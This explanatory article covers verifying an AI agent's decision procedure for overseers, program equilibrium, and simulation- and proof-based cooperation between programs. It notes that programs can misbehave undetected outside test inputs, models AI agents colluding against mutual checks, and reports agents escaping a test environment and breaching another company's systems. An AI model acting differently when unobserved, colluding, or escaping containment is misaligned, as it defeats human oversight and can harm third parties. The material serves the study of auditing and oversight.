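# Can a decision procedure be made verifiable to overseers without changing its behaviour?

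## What it means to verify a decision procedure

Verifying a decision procedure means establishing, in a way that another party can check, what an agent will do in the situations it may meet. The agent might be a person following a rule or a company bound by its bylaws, but most of the theory concerns software, because one party can give another its code. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, while other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code.

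*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If Bobble and its assistant cooperate with her, the arrangement earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice cannot tell which kind of assistant she would be hiring, so she declines. An honest Bobble misses out on $25,000 as a result and would like to show her what its assistant will do.

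An overseer learns something about an agent's policy and then chooses a response that affects the agent. Suppose Alice oversees an agent that Bobble designed. The question is whether Bobble can make the agent's decision procedure verifiable to Alice without changing the agent's behaviour.

### Program, policy and decision procedure

Alice could ask to know the agent's program, its policy, or its decision procedure. The program is the text that runs. The policy is the full rule that maps everything the agent may observe to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The decision procedure is the method that produces the policy from goals and beliefs.

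In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the policy, which they call an "agent function", from the program text, which they call an "agent program". An agent function is an abstract mapping from sequences of observations to actions. Every program running on a given machine produces exactly one such function, but many functions cannot be produced by any program on that machine because none can deliver the right action in time. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time first, so the policy it produces is a losing one. A policy therefore depends on both the program and the machine that runs it. If a program is rewritten in a more readable form that gives the same answers more slowly, its policy may change wherever timing matters.

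*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a standard example of a decision procedure, in which the agent uses its beliefs and latest observation to compute the expected value of each available action, then takes the action with the highest value. Rival decision theories compute expected value differently because they disagree about how an agent should imagine the consequences of an action it has not taken. They still recommend the same action as long as the agent's choice is correlated with the rest of the situation only through its effects. Several procedures can therefore produce the same policy, and an overseer who sees only the policy cannot tell which procedure produced it. The theories can recommend different actions when someone is predicting the agent, as an overseer does.

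Knowing the procedure is not enough either. "Maximise the client's expected return" leads to different trades depending on whether the assistant believes the market will rise or fall. Alice needs to know the policy, and the program and the procedure matter to her as ways of finding it out.

### Two readings of "without changing its behaviour"

Bobble might mean either of two things when it asks for a way to satisfy Alice that leaves its assistant's behaviour alone.

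On the first reading, Bobble wants a checkable version of the assistant that gives the same outputs. A change to a program is output-preserving if the changed program gives the same output as the original for every input. Whether such a version exists and how hard it is to produce are questions about programs.

The second reading concerns incentives. Bobble chose its policy while Alice could not see it. A policy is optimal when disclosed if the designer would still choose it knowing that the overseer can read it. Here is a complete program for which the first condition holds and the second fails:

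```
def agent(observation):
    return "defect"
```

The program's text is very easy to check, and anyone can translate it into another language or a table without changing its outputs. But once Alice can read it, Bobble no longer wants those outputs. While she cannot read it, the program serves Bobble well. If she trusts the assistant blindly, defecting brings Bobble $150,000 where cooperating would bring $25,000, and if she walks away Bobble gets nothing in either case. Once she can read it, she always walks away, so Bobble earns nothing, whereas a program that returned "cooperate" would have earned it $25,000.

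In the opposite failure, a policy is optimal when disclosed, but nobody can disclose it without changing its outputs. Suppose the assistant is honest and trades using a million lines of tangled code. Bobble would keep this policy even with Alice watching. But the only version her programmer can check is a fifty-line replacement that buys and holds an index fund, and on most days it trades differently from the original.

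Whether a policy passes the second test depends on who reads it. A rule that reassures a client may also help a thief. Game theorists have an older term, commitment, for fixing a policy that the other party sees before responding, and much of what we know about the second reading comes from their work on it.

### The ladder of access

How much Alice can establish depends on how much access Bobble gives her. At the lowest level, she can only send the assistant inputs of her choice and read the outputs. Auditors call this black-box access, a term that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows from security and software testing. Such access can reveal a lot. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, for instance a risk set too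 low for some subgroup of patients. Their auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only request predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The affected subgroups were large, though, at 6% to 13% of the patients. A policy that misbehaves on one input in a billion is much harder to catch, and one that misbehaves only outside the tests is harder still. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if the observer sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on the others without detection. Testing deters bad behaviour only where the agent cannot tell a test from real use.

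Alice may instead have a noisy signal, such as Bobble's record with earlier clients or the knowledge that its assistant belongs to the same model family as one she already trusts. This rung does not always give her more information than the one below it, since she can learn less from a weak signal than from a few good queries. Duclaux and colleagues describe signals with a transparency map, which assigns to each program the belief an observer will hold when facing it. A belief here is a probability distribution over all the programs the designer might have submitted. The observer learns nothing if the map assigns the same belief to every program, and learns as much as the code would reveal if the map assigns to each program a belief that identifies it with certainty. Partial information lies between these extremes.

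The next option is a running copy of the assistant, which Alice puts in a sandbox, an isolated environment she controls, and presents with the situation she cares about. She then knows which model is answering, which she doesn't when she sends queries to Bobble's servers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studies auditors who lack this assurance and must work out whether a developer has reported its model's real response to a query or the response to some other input. But a run covers only the situation Alice sets up, and it is informative only if the copy acts as the original will. Kovařík and colleagues have to assume that it does. In their model, the assistant either never learns that someone is simulating it or cannot react to the fact.

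*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls a program's source code a written specification of how the program will behave. If Alice has the source code and knows the machine that runs it, she has a complete specification of the policy. She still has to work out what the code implies, which can be most of the work of verifying a neural network, since its text is a very long list of numbers.

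The strongest kind of verification is a proof about all inputs, and it is the only kind from which Alice can learn about inputs that nobody has tried. The proof is only as reliable as the proof system it is written in, which must be sound (able to prove only true statements). It helps Alice only if it is about the program that Bobble runs.

Overseers seldom get to choose their level of access. A business that deploys another firm's model usually has the logs, the prompts and the records of the agent's actions, but not the model's weights or training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes this as grey-box access. Goyal and colleagues write that firms resist giving more because of trade secrets and privacy, and that even query access can let outsiders reverse-engineer or copy a model. The terms of access can matter as much as the kind. After OpenAI's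 agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### Why equal outputs do not mean equal proofs

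Two programs can have the same policy but differ greatly in how easy it is to prove things about them, because a proof has to be based on the program's text, and many different texts can implement the same policy.

Suppose two programs each take a positive whole number n as input. The first ignores n and returns "cooperate". The second returns "cooperate" if 2n + 2 is the sum of two prime numbers and "defect" if it is not. If every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, the programs have identical outputs. Proving that the first always cooperates takes one line, but proving the same of the second would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. A client who had tested both programs on a million inputs would have the same evidence about each.

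Whether a search can verify a fact depends on how long a proof it can consider, even when the fact is trivial. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none within a fixed number of characters. The opponent is a single instruction to defect. With a limit of ten characters, the search fails because no proof is that short, and the program cooperates with an agent that is certain to defect. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, the search succeeds, although the opponent is the same. This limit is the program's proof budget, usually written k. A policy is therefore verifiable only to a given overseer, from a given text, within a given budget. Critch and colleagues call cooperation "legible" when a bounded search can confirm it, and contrast this with cooperation buried in "spaghetti code".

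### Games, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The second reading needs some game theory. In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is any choice that gives them the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone plays a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone.

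A choice may be a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to actions. Suppose Bobble cooperates with probability p. Alice's average gain from trusting Bobble, in thousands of dollars, is then 25p − 100(1 − p) = 125p − 100, which is positive only if p exceeds 4/5. But if there is any chance she will trust Bobble unseen, its best response is to defect with certainty. Alice therefore walks away in every Nash equilibrium of this game.

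Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. For example, a guard can watch one of two equally valuable doors, and a thief can try one. If the guard is sure to watch the front, the thief will try the back. The guard should then watch the back, so the thief should switch to the front, and so on. In the only equilibrium, each picks a door by tossing a fair coin. Someone who reads the guard's program learns that the guard is equally likely to watch either door, but not which one the guard will watch tonight, unless the program also determines how the coin lands.

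Most of the literature on programs that read one another uses a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In the version used throughout, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the customary terms, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2 is the reward, 0 the punishment, 3 the temptation and −1 the sucker's payoff. Defecting yields 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. If the other player randomises, cooperating with probability q, defecting yields 3q on average and cooperating yields 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever q is. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer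 mutual cooperation.

"Cooperate" in this game means only that the players serve each other's interests, which outsiders may have reason to dislike. For example, Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model two AI agents colluding when they should be checking each other.

The argument for defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that neither player's action can depend on what the other will do. Suppose instead that each player submits a program, and that each program receives the other's text as input before it picks an action. The Prisoner's Dilemma is then the base game, meaning the game whose actions the programs choose, and the players are designers who choose the programs' texts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer would gain by changing only their own program.

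## Programs that compare or run each other's code

A program game is the game that designers play when they submit programs that read one another. Write pᵢ for player i's program and uᵢ for player i's payoff function in the base game. With two players, the first designer's payoff is

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) is what p₁ outputs when its input is the text of p₂. A program equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which each move is a text. Each designer is in the position of both Alice and Bobble, because their program is open to inspection and also does the inspecting.

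These payoffs are defined only if every program produces an output. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) ensures this by using a programming language without loops, so every program stops. Some programs also refer to their own text, which the rules of the game can supply. Alternatively, the designer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) were the first to show that programs that read each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) showed it again. All four used essentially the same program. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs such programs can sustain in other games. Tennenholtz, who introduced the term program equilibrium, built on John von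 Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that all four describe treats its opponent purely as a file:

```
def exact_match(opponent_text, my_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both designers submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects. The deviating designer then gets at most 0, by defecting too, so neither designer can gain by deviating. The program also can't be exploited, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates in return.

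Exact matching is a surprisingly strong form of verification. The same text on the same machine has the same policy, so a single comparison establishes what the opponent would do on every input. Nobody has to understand the code or prove anything about it. The catch is that this works for only one text. Suppose the second designer adds a comment, a line that the machine ignores:

```
def exact_match(opponent_text, my_text):
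    # cooperate only with an identical copy
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Each program now detects that the texts differ, so both defect, and both designers get 0 instead of 2, although each wrote a program meant to cooperate. Oesterheld tells Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the AXRP podcast, that an extra space would have the same effect, as would writing the test the other way round ("if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who work separately, on programs that do more than play one small game, will almost never write the same one.

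Strictly speaking, the comment does change the program's outputs. The program compares its opponent's text with its own, which now includes the comment, so the new version defects against the original where the original would have cooperated. The designer could instead store the original text inside the new program and compare opponents with that. The new program would then give the same output as the original on every input. But this is even worse for the designer. The new program cooperates with the original, while the original defects because the new program's text doesn't exactly match its own. The designer gets −1, which is 3 points less than without the rewrite, even though the rewrite changes no outputs.

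One response is to loosen the test, as Nakayama does by generalising Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with similar programs as well as identical ones. But Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they give the same outputs. Any similarity test that always gives an answer must therefore reject some programs that behave identically or accept some that do not.

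Cruder tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected.

### The folk theorems

The exact-match program can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. To say how much, Tennenholtz uses the lowest payoff that the other players can hold player i down to when i responds as well as possible. This is player i's minimax payoff:

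vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 0, since the other player's harshest move is to defect, and the best reply is to defect too. A set of payoffs is individually rational if everyone gets at least their minimax payoff. It is feasible if the players can reach it with some combination of mixed strategies, each player randomising independently.

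Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

The proof extends the exact-match program. Every player submits the same program, which contains a table of the strategies that produce the desired payoffs and, for each player j, the strategies the others use to hold j to the minimax payoff vⱼ. The program compares its own text with the others. If all of them match, it plays its part in the desired outcome. If player j's text is different, it plays its part in punishing j. A designer who deviates alone therefore gets at most vⱼ, which is no more than the desired outcome pays them. Conversely, no equilibrium can pay a player less than the minimax payoff. With two players, this is because each player i has a mixed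 strategy that secures vᵢ whatever the other does, and could submit a program that plays it.

The theorem allows some unequal outcomes. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the second player averages 2.4 and the first 0.8. The first player accepts this because any change to their program would trigger permanent defection and leave them with 0. The second player could even cooperate only a third of the time, and the first would then average 0. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program does better than one that defects if the other program always defects. Readable programs make cooperation possible in a single round, but they don't determine which of the many equilibria the designers will reach.

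Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so they cannot achieve some good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a game in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. If each fights with probability p, independently of the other, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3.125. If they could toss one coin to decide who fights, each would expect 5.

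Kalai and colleagues make such outcomes possible with a jointly controlled lottery. In its simplest form, each player secretly picks 0 or 1 and builds the number into the rule that will play for them. If the numbers match, player 1 fights, and otherwise player 2 does. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot shift the odds. Kalai and colleagues use lotteries of this kind to prove that a single collection of rules can sustain every individually rational payoff in a two-player game, including payoffs that require the players to correlate their actions.

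Their model also differs from Tennenholtz's in that each player submits a commitment device, an abstract rule that assigns an action to every device the opponent might choose. A device has no text, so a stray comment can't make it fail, but the model doesn't specify how one player would check which device the other has chosen. Commitment is also voluntary, so a player can decline to use a device that responds to the other's and play the base game as usual, with their action hidden until the end.

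A device responds to the opponent's device and never to the action it produces. Kalai and colleagues explain why with the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each would have to be $50 below the other. A program that runs its opponent to find out the opponent's action faces a similar circularity.

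### Running the other program

The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent and copies the result:

```
def mirror(opponent):
    return opponent(mirror)
```

This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, and also if only one side simulates. If one designer publishes `mirror` before the other chooses a program, the other has good reason to submit one that cooperates. But if both submit `mirror`, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither returns an action.

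Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at the opponent at all:

```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. Let R be the expected number of runs, including the first. The first run starts another with probability 1 − ε, and that one begins a chain of the same expected length, so R = 1 + (1 − ε)R, which gives R = 1/ε. If ε is 1%, there are 100 runs on average, of which 99 are simulations. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the action of the run it called, so two copies are certain to cooperate, however small ε is.

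Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without running the opponent corresponds to the first round, and running the opponent corresponds to remembering its previous move. He shows that other strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and that the programs inherit the strategies' properties.

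Does it ever pay to submit something else against this program? Suppose a designer's program cooperates with probability q. When the grounded program simulates it, it sees cooperation with the same probability q, so it cooperates with probability

r = ε + (1 − ε)q.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gains the other player 3, relative to defecting. The designer's expected payoff is therefore 3r − q. Substituting for r gives

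3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is less than 2/3, the payoff rises with q, so the best choice is to cooperate with certainty, which gives a payoff of 2. At ε = 2/3 every q gives the same payoff, and above 2/3 defection is better. Two grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld's note gives the same bound.

A designer would normally choose a much smaller ε, because the program is slightly exploitable. Against an opponent that always defects, it still cooperates with probability ε, which lowers its designer's average payoff by ε and raises the opponent's by 3ε. Reducing ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. Filan objects that most of the computation is wasted, since two copies keep simulating each other without producing an answer until the coin ends the chain. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could detect the pattern, draw the length of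 the chain at random and skip the intermediate runs.

The grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, where defecting would have earned 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake. A designer might choose at random from a series of programs in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the one before it. The second program would then defect against an opponent that exploits the first. But he thinks that in a real tournament an unconditional cooperator is more likely to have been written by someone who misunderstood the game, and that entrants should mostly try to exploit it.

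### Rewrites that change no outputs

The grounded program runs its opponent but never examines the opponent's code. The opponent's designer can therefore add a comment, rename every variable or translate the code into a more readable form without changing the grounded program's response, as long as the outputs stay the same. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, count this insensitivity to rewriting among the main advantages of simulation. Another advantage is that simulation works on programs nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network, which can still be run even if every attempt to prove something about its output fails.

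The grounded program needs information only about how the opponent acts towards it, not about the opponent's whole policy, so it may cooperate with an opponent that would behave terribly towards every other program.

A program that only simulates its opponent can still base its decision on the opponent's source text, because it can choose which program to run the opponent against. Suppose program A runs program B against a test program that cooperates only if B's code contains no comments. If B is a grounded program, it will usually simulate the test program and copy its action, so B's action will reveal whether B's code contains comments. Cooper and colleagues rule this out by defining a "simulationist" program as one that refers to the other programs only by running them, and only against the programs in the game or other simulationist programs.

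### Three or more players

The natural extension of the grounded program to three players, which runs both opponents whenever the coin doesn't end the chain, usually never halts when ε is small. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end if ε is below 1/2. The whole process stops if the first run ends immediately or if both of the runs it starts eventually stop, so the probability h of stopping satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For small ε, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 1%, the programs have about a 1% chance of ever producing an answer.

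A program can avoid this by picking one opponent at random and simulating only that one. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma when ε is at most 1/3. There, a program that finds a defection can punish everybody by defecting. It isn't enough when the punishment has to fall on the right player. In one of their games, player 1 can punish player 2 only by transferring 3 units from player 2 to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by the opposite transfer. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may only have been retaliating against player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

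Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the front of the list, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs every program in the game, including itself, on shortened versions of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.03, the program runs every program on the list that starts at 0.03 and on the list that starts at 0.4. All the runs stop at the same number because they use the same list.

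In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game. A run that starts at the stopping number is round one, a run that starts one number earlier is round two, and the real decision is the final round. Each program has access to the full history of earlier rounds and can compute who defected first. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, because a shortened list looks like any other list.

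Cooper and colleagues recover a full folk theorem for programs with shared randomness. These programs can sustain any payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff and that the players could reach by correlating their actions. The same simulations recur, so a program that reruns each one has an infinite expected running time when ε is small. If the program stores and reuses the results, its expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

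This approach requires more coordination. Oesterheld tells Filan that the results depend on everyone using the same list and the same ε. If the designers choose different values of ε, their programs still stop, but they are no longer playing a recognisable repeated game. This brings back some of the need for prior agreement that simulation was supposed to remove, although a stray comment in the code still does no harm.

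Shared randomness also creates an exception to the rule that rewriting a program without changing its outputs carries no penalty. Each program has a private list of random numbers in addition to the shared one, and the folk theorem relies on punishing programs that use the private list. Ideally, programs would be punished only if the private numbers affected their outputs, but no algorithm can decide that in general. Cooper and colleagues therefore have their programs check whether an opponent reads the private list at all. A program rewritten to read a private number and then ignore it may be punished even though its outputs are unchanged.

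### What is lost without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, some equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

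Suppose pirate 1's program uses one of its random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so each simulation produces a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other simulation and of what pirate 1 actually does. If the two programs respond to a simulated defection by hiring a lawyer, both will hire one with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1 gets 9 when both do and 14 or 10 otherwise, for an average of 10.75, which is better than cooperating. Responding with defection doesn't work either, since pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Simulating more rounds doesn't help, because pirate 1's program can base its decision on a random number that stays on the list in every round.

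Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, provided that the programs don't punish opponents by running forever. Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can sustain it, so simulation tolerates rewrites but misses some outcomes that text comparison can reach.

The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because its payoff expression, 3r − q, is the sum of one part that depends only on the other player's action and one that depends only on one's own, so correlation between the two actions makes no difference. For games with this property and any number of players, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. For general two-player games, they leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain.

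In some games, whether players cooperate can depend on how many independent simulations one runs of the other. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 2's program keeps it all with probability g and is otherwise fair. If player 1 simulates the program once and sends the money only after seeing a fair result, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. Player 2 then does best by cheating a quarter of the time, which yields $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), and player 2 does best by never cheating. Simulation is free in this game, and the calculation changes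 if player 1 has to pay for each run.

### Opponents of a different design

Two designers who both want robust cooperation may choose different methods. One might submit the grounded program, and the other a program that looks for a mathematical proof about its opponent. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether such programs cooperate with each other.

The easiest case is a program that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". The proof is short when the opponent is the grounded program. The grounded program either cooperates without looking at the proof-based program or copies its action, so it cooperates if the proof-based program does. The proof-based program finds this proof, and both programs cooperate.

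Oesterheld shows that the grounded program also cooperates with DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate outright. This result depends on Löb's theorem, a theorem of logic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairing the grounded program with either of these two, or pairing the two with each other, gives an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate. The exact-match program cooperates with none of them, because their texts differ from its own.

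PrudentBot, a stricter proof-based program, cooperates with the grounded program only if its test for exploitable opponents is loose enough. It is designed to exploit unconditional cooperators, so before cooperating it also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The grounded program fails a strict version of this test because it cooperates with everyone at least a fraction ε of the time. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot require defection only with some minimum probability θ. If θ is no higher than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects because the grounded program cooperates unconditionally too often to pass the test. For example, with ε at 1%, the programs cooperate if θ is 99%, but PrudentBot defects if θ is 99.5%.

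## Programs that act on proofs about the other player

Instead of running its opponent, a program can read the opponent's text, search for a mathematical proof of what it will do, and act on the result. The simplest such rule is to cooperate if and only if there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two programs with this rule meet, each one's action depends on whether a proof exists about the other's. Although this dependence looks circular, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the proof exists.

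### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a machine to apply. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a short program can check a proof without interpreting the statements. Most work on this subject uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA's statements are only about numbers, but numbers can encode programs and proofs, much as they do in a computer's memory. "This program cooperates when given that text" and "this statement has a proof" can therefore both be written as statements of arithmetic.

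Write ⊢ φ when PA proves the statement φ. Write □φ, read as "φ is provable", for the statement of arithmetic that a proof of φ in PA exists. The first is a remark about PA from the outside, while the second can itself appear in PA's proofs. PA can reason about its own proofs because of these facts:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ, because PA can reproduce the check of any actual proof.
- ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
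- ⊢ □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

If PA is sound, whatever it proves is true, so □φ → φ holds for every φ. But PA cannot prove every statement of this form. Löb's theorem identifies the ones it can prove:

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. This restricts PA, but it also gives a way of obtaining proofs. To show that φ has a proof, it is enough to prove in PA that φ would be true if it had one. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the patient's belief in it. A patient who reasons as PA does, and sees that believing in the cure would make it work, will come to believe in it, so the cure will work.

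The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that ⊢ □φ → φ. Logicians have a standard method for building a sentence Ψ such that ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), so Ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument then goes like this:

1. Working inside PA, suppose □Ψ. Then □(□Ψ → φ), because PA proves that Ψ is equivalent to the part in brackets.
2. □Ψ also gives □□Ψ, and combining this with step 1 gives □φ.
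3. By the initial assumption, □φ gives φ. PA has therefore proved □Ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to Ψ, so ⊢ Ψ, and hence ⊢ □Ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give ⊢ φ.

If φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, i.e. that it never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

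### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the name FairBot to the program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fairbot) returns cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

FairBot is an idealisation. It searches for a proof with no limit on length, so a real computer running it would search forever if no proof existed.

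FairBot is unexploitable because PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates with it, so the opponent does cooperate. A designer who submits any program against FairBot therefore gets 2 if both programs cooperate and at most 0 if FairBot defects.

Two FairBots are thus in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that they do, although mutual defection also seems to fit the rule. Barasz and colleagues give a version of his proof that treats the two as separate programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, so their code need not be identical. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

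1. FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A, so ⊢ □A → B. In the same way, ⊢ □B → A.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. Anyone who has a proof of A ∧ B can extract a proof of each half, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

PA proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed and both programs do cooperate.

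The same argument cannot establish mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that the other player cooperates. A proof in PA that both players defect rules out a proof that they cooperate only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Since the derivation uses only the condition that each program tests, FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share a core strong enough for the argument. In one of Barasz and colleagues' examples, a FairBot whose proof system includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one whose system includes the opposite axiom. However, a FairBot with a false axiom is no longer guaranteed to be unexploitable.

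FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose action depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that the two take the same action against everyone. With unlimited proofs, a designer can therefore rewrite a program without changing how modal agents treat it, provided that PA can prove that the new version always acts as the old one did. The exact-match program isn't a modal agent, since a stray comment in its opponent's code changes its response.

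No computer could run a modal agent, but a computer can work out what any two of them would do against each other. According to *A primer on provability logic*, this is possible because the agents' rules translate into a simple logic of □, in which circular definitions like FairBot's have exactly one solution and an algorithm can find it. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that does this calculation.

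### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

Like the grounded program, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, instead of exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They give a deliberately silly example in which a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but almost certainly won't. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return.

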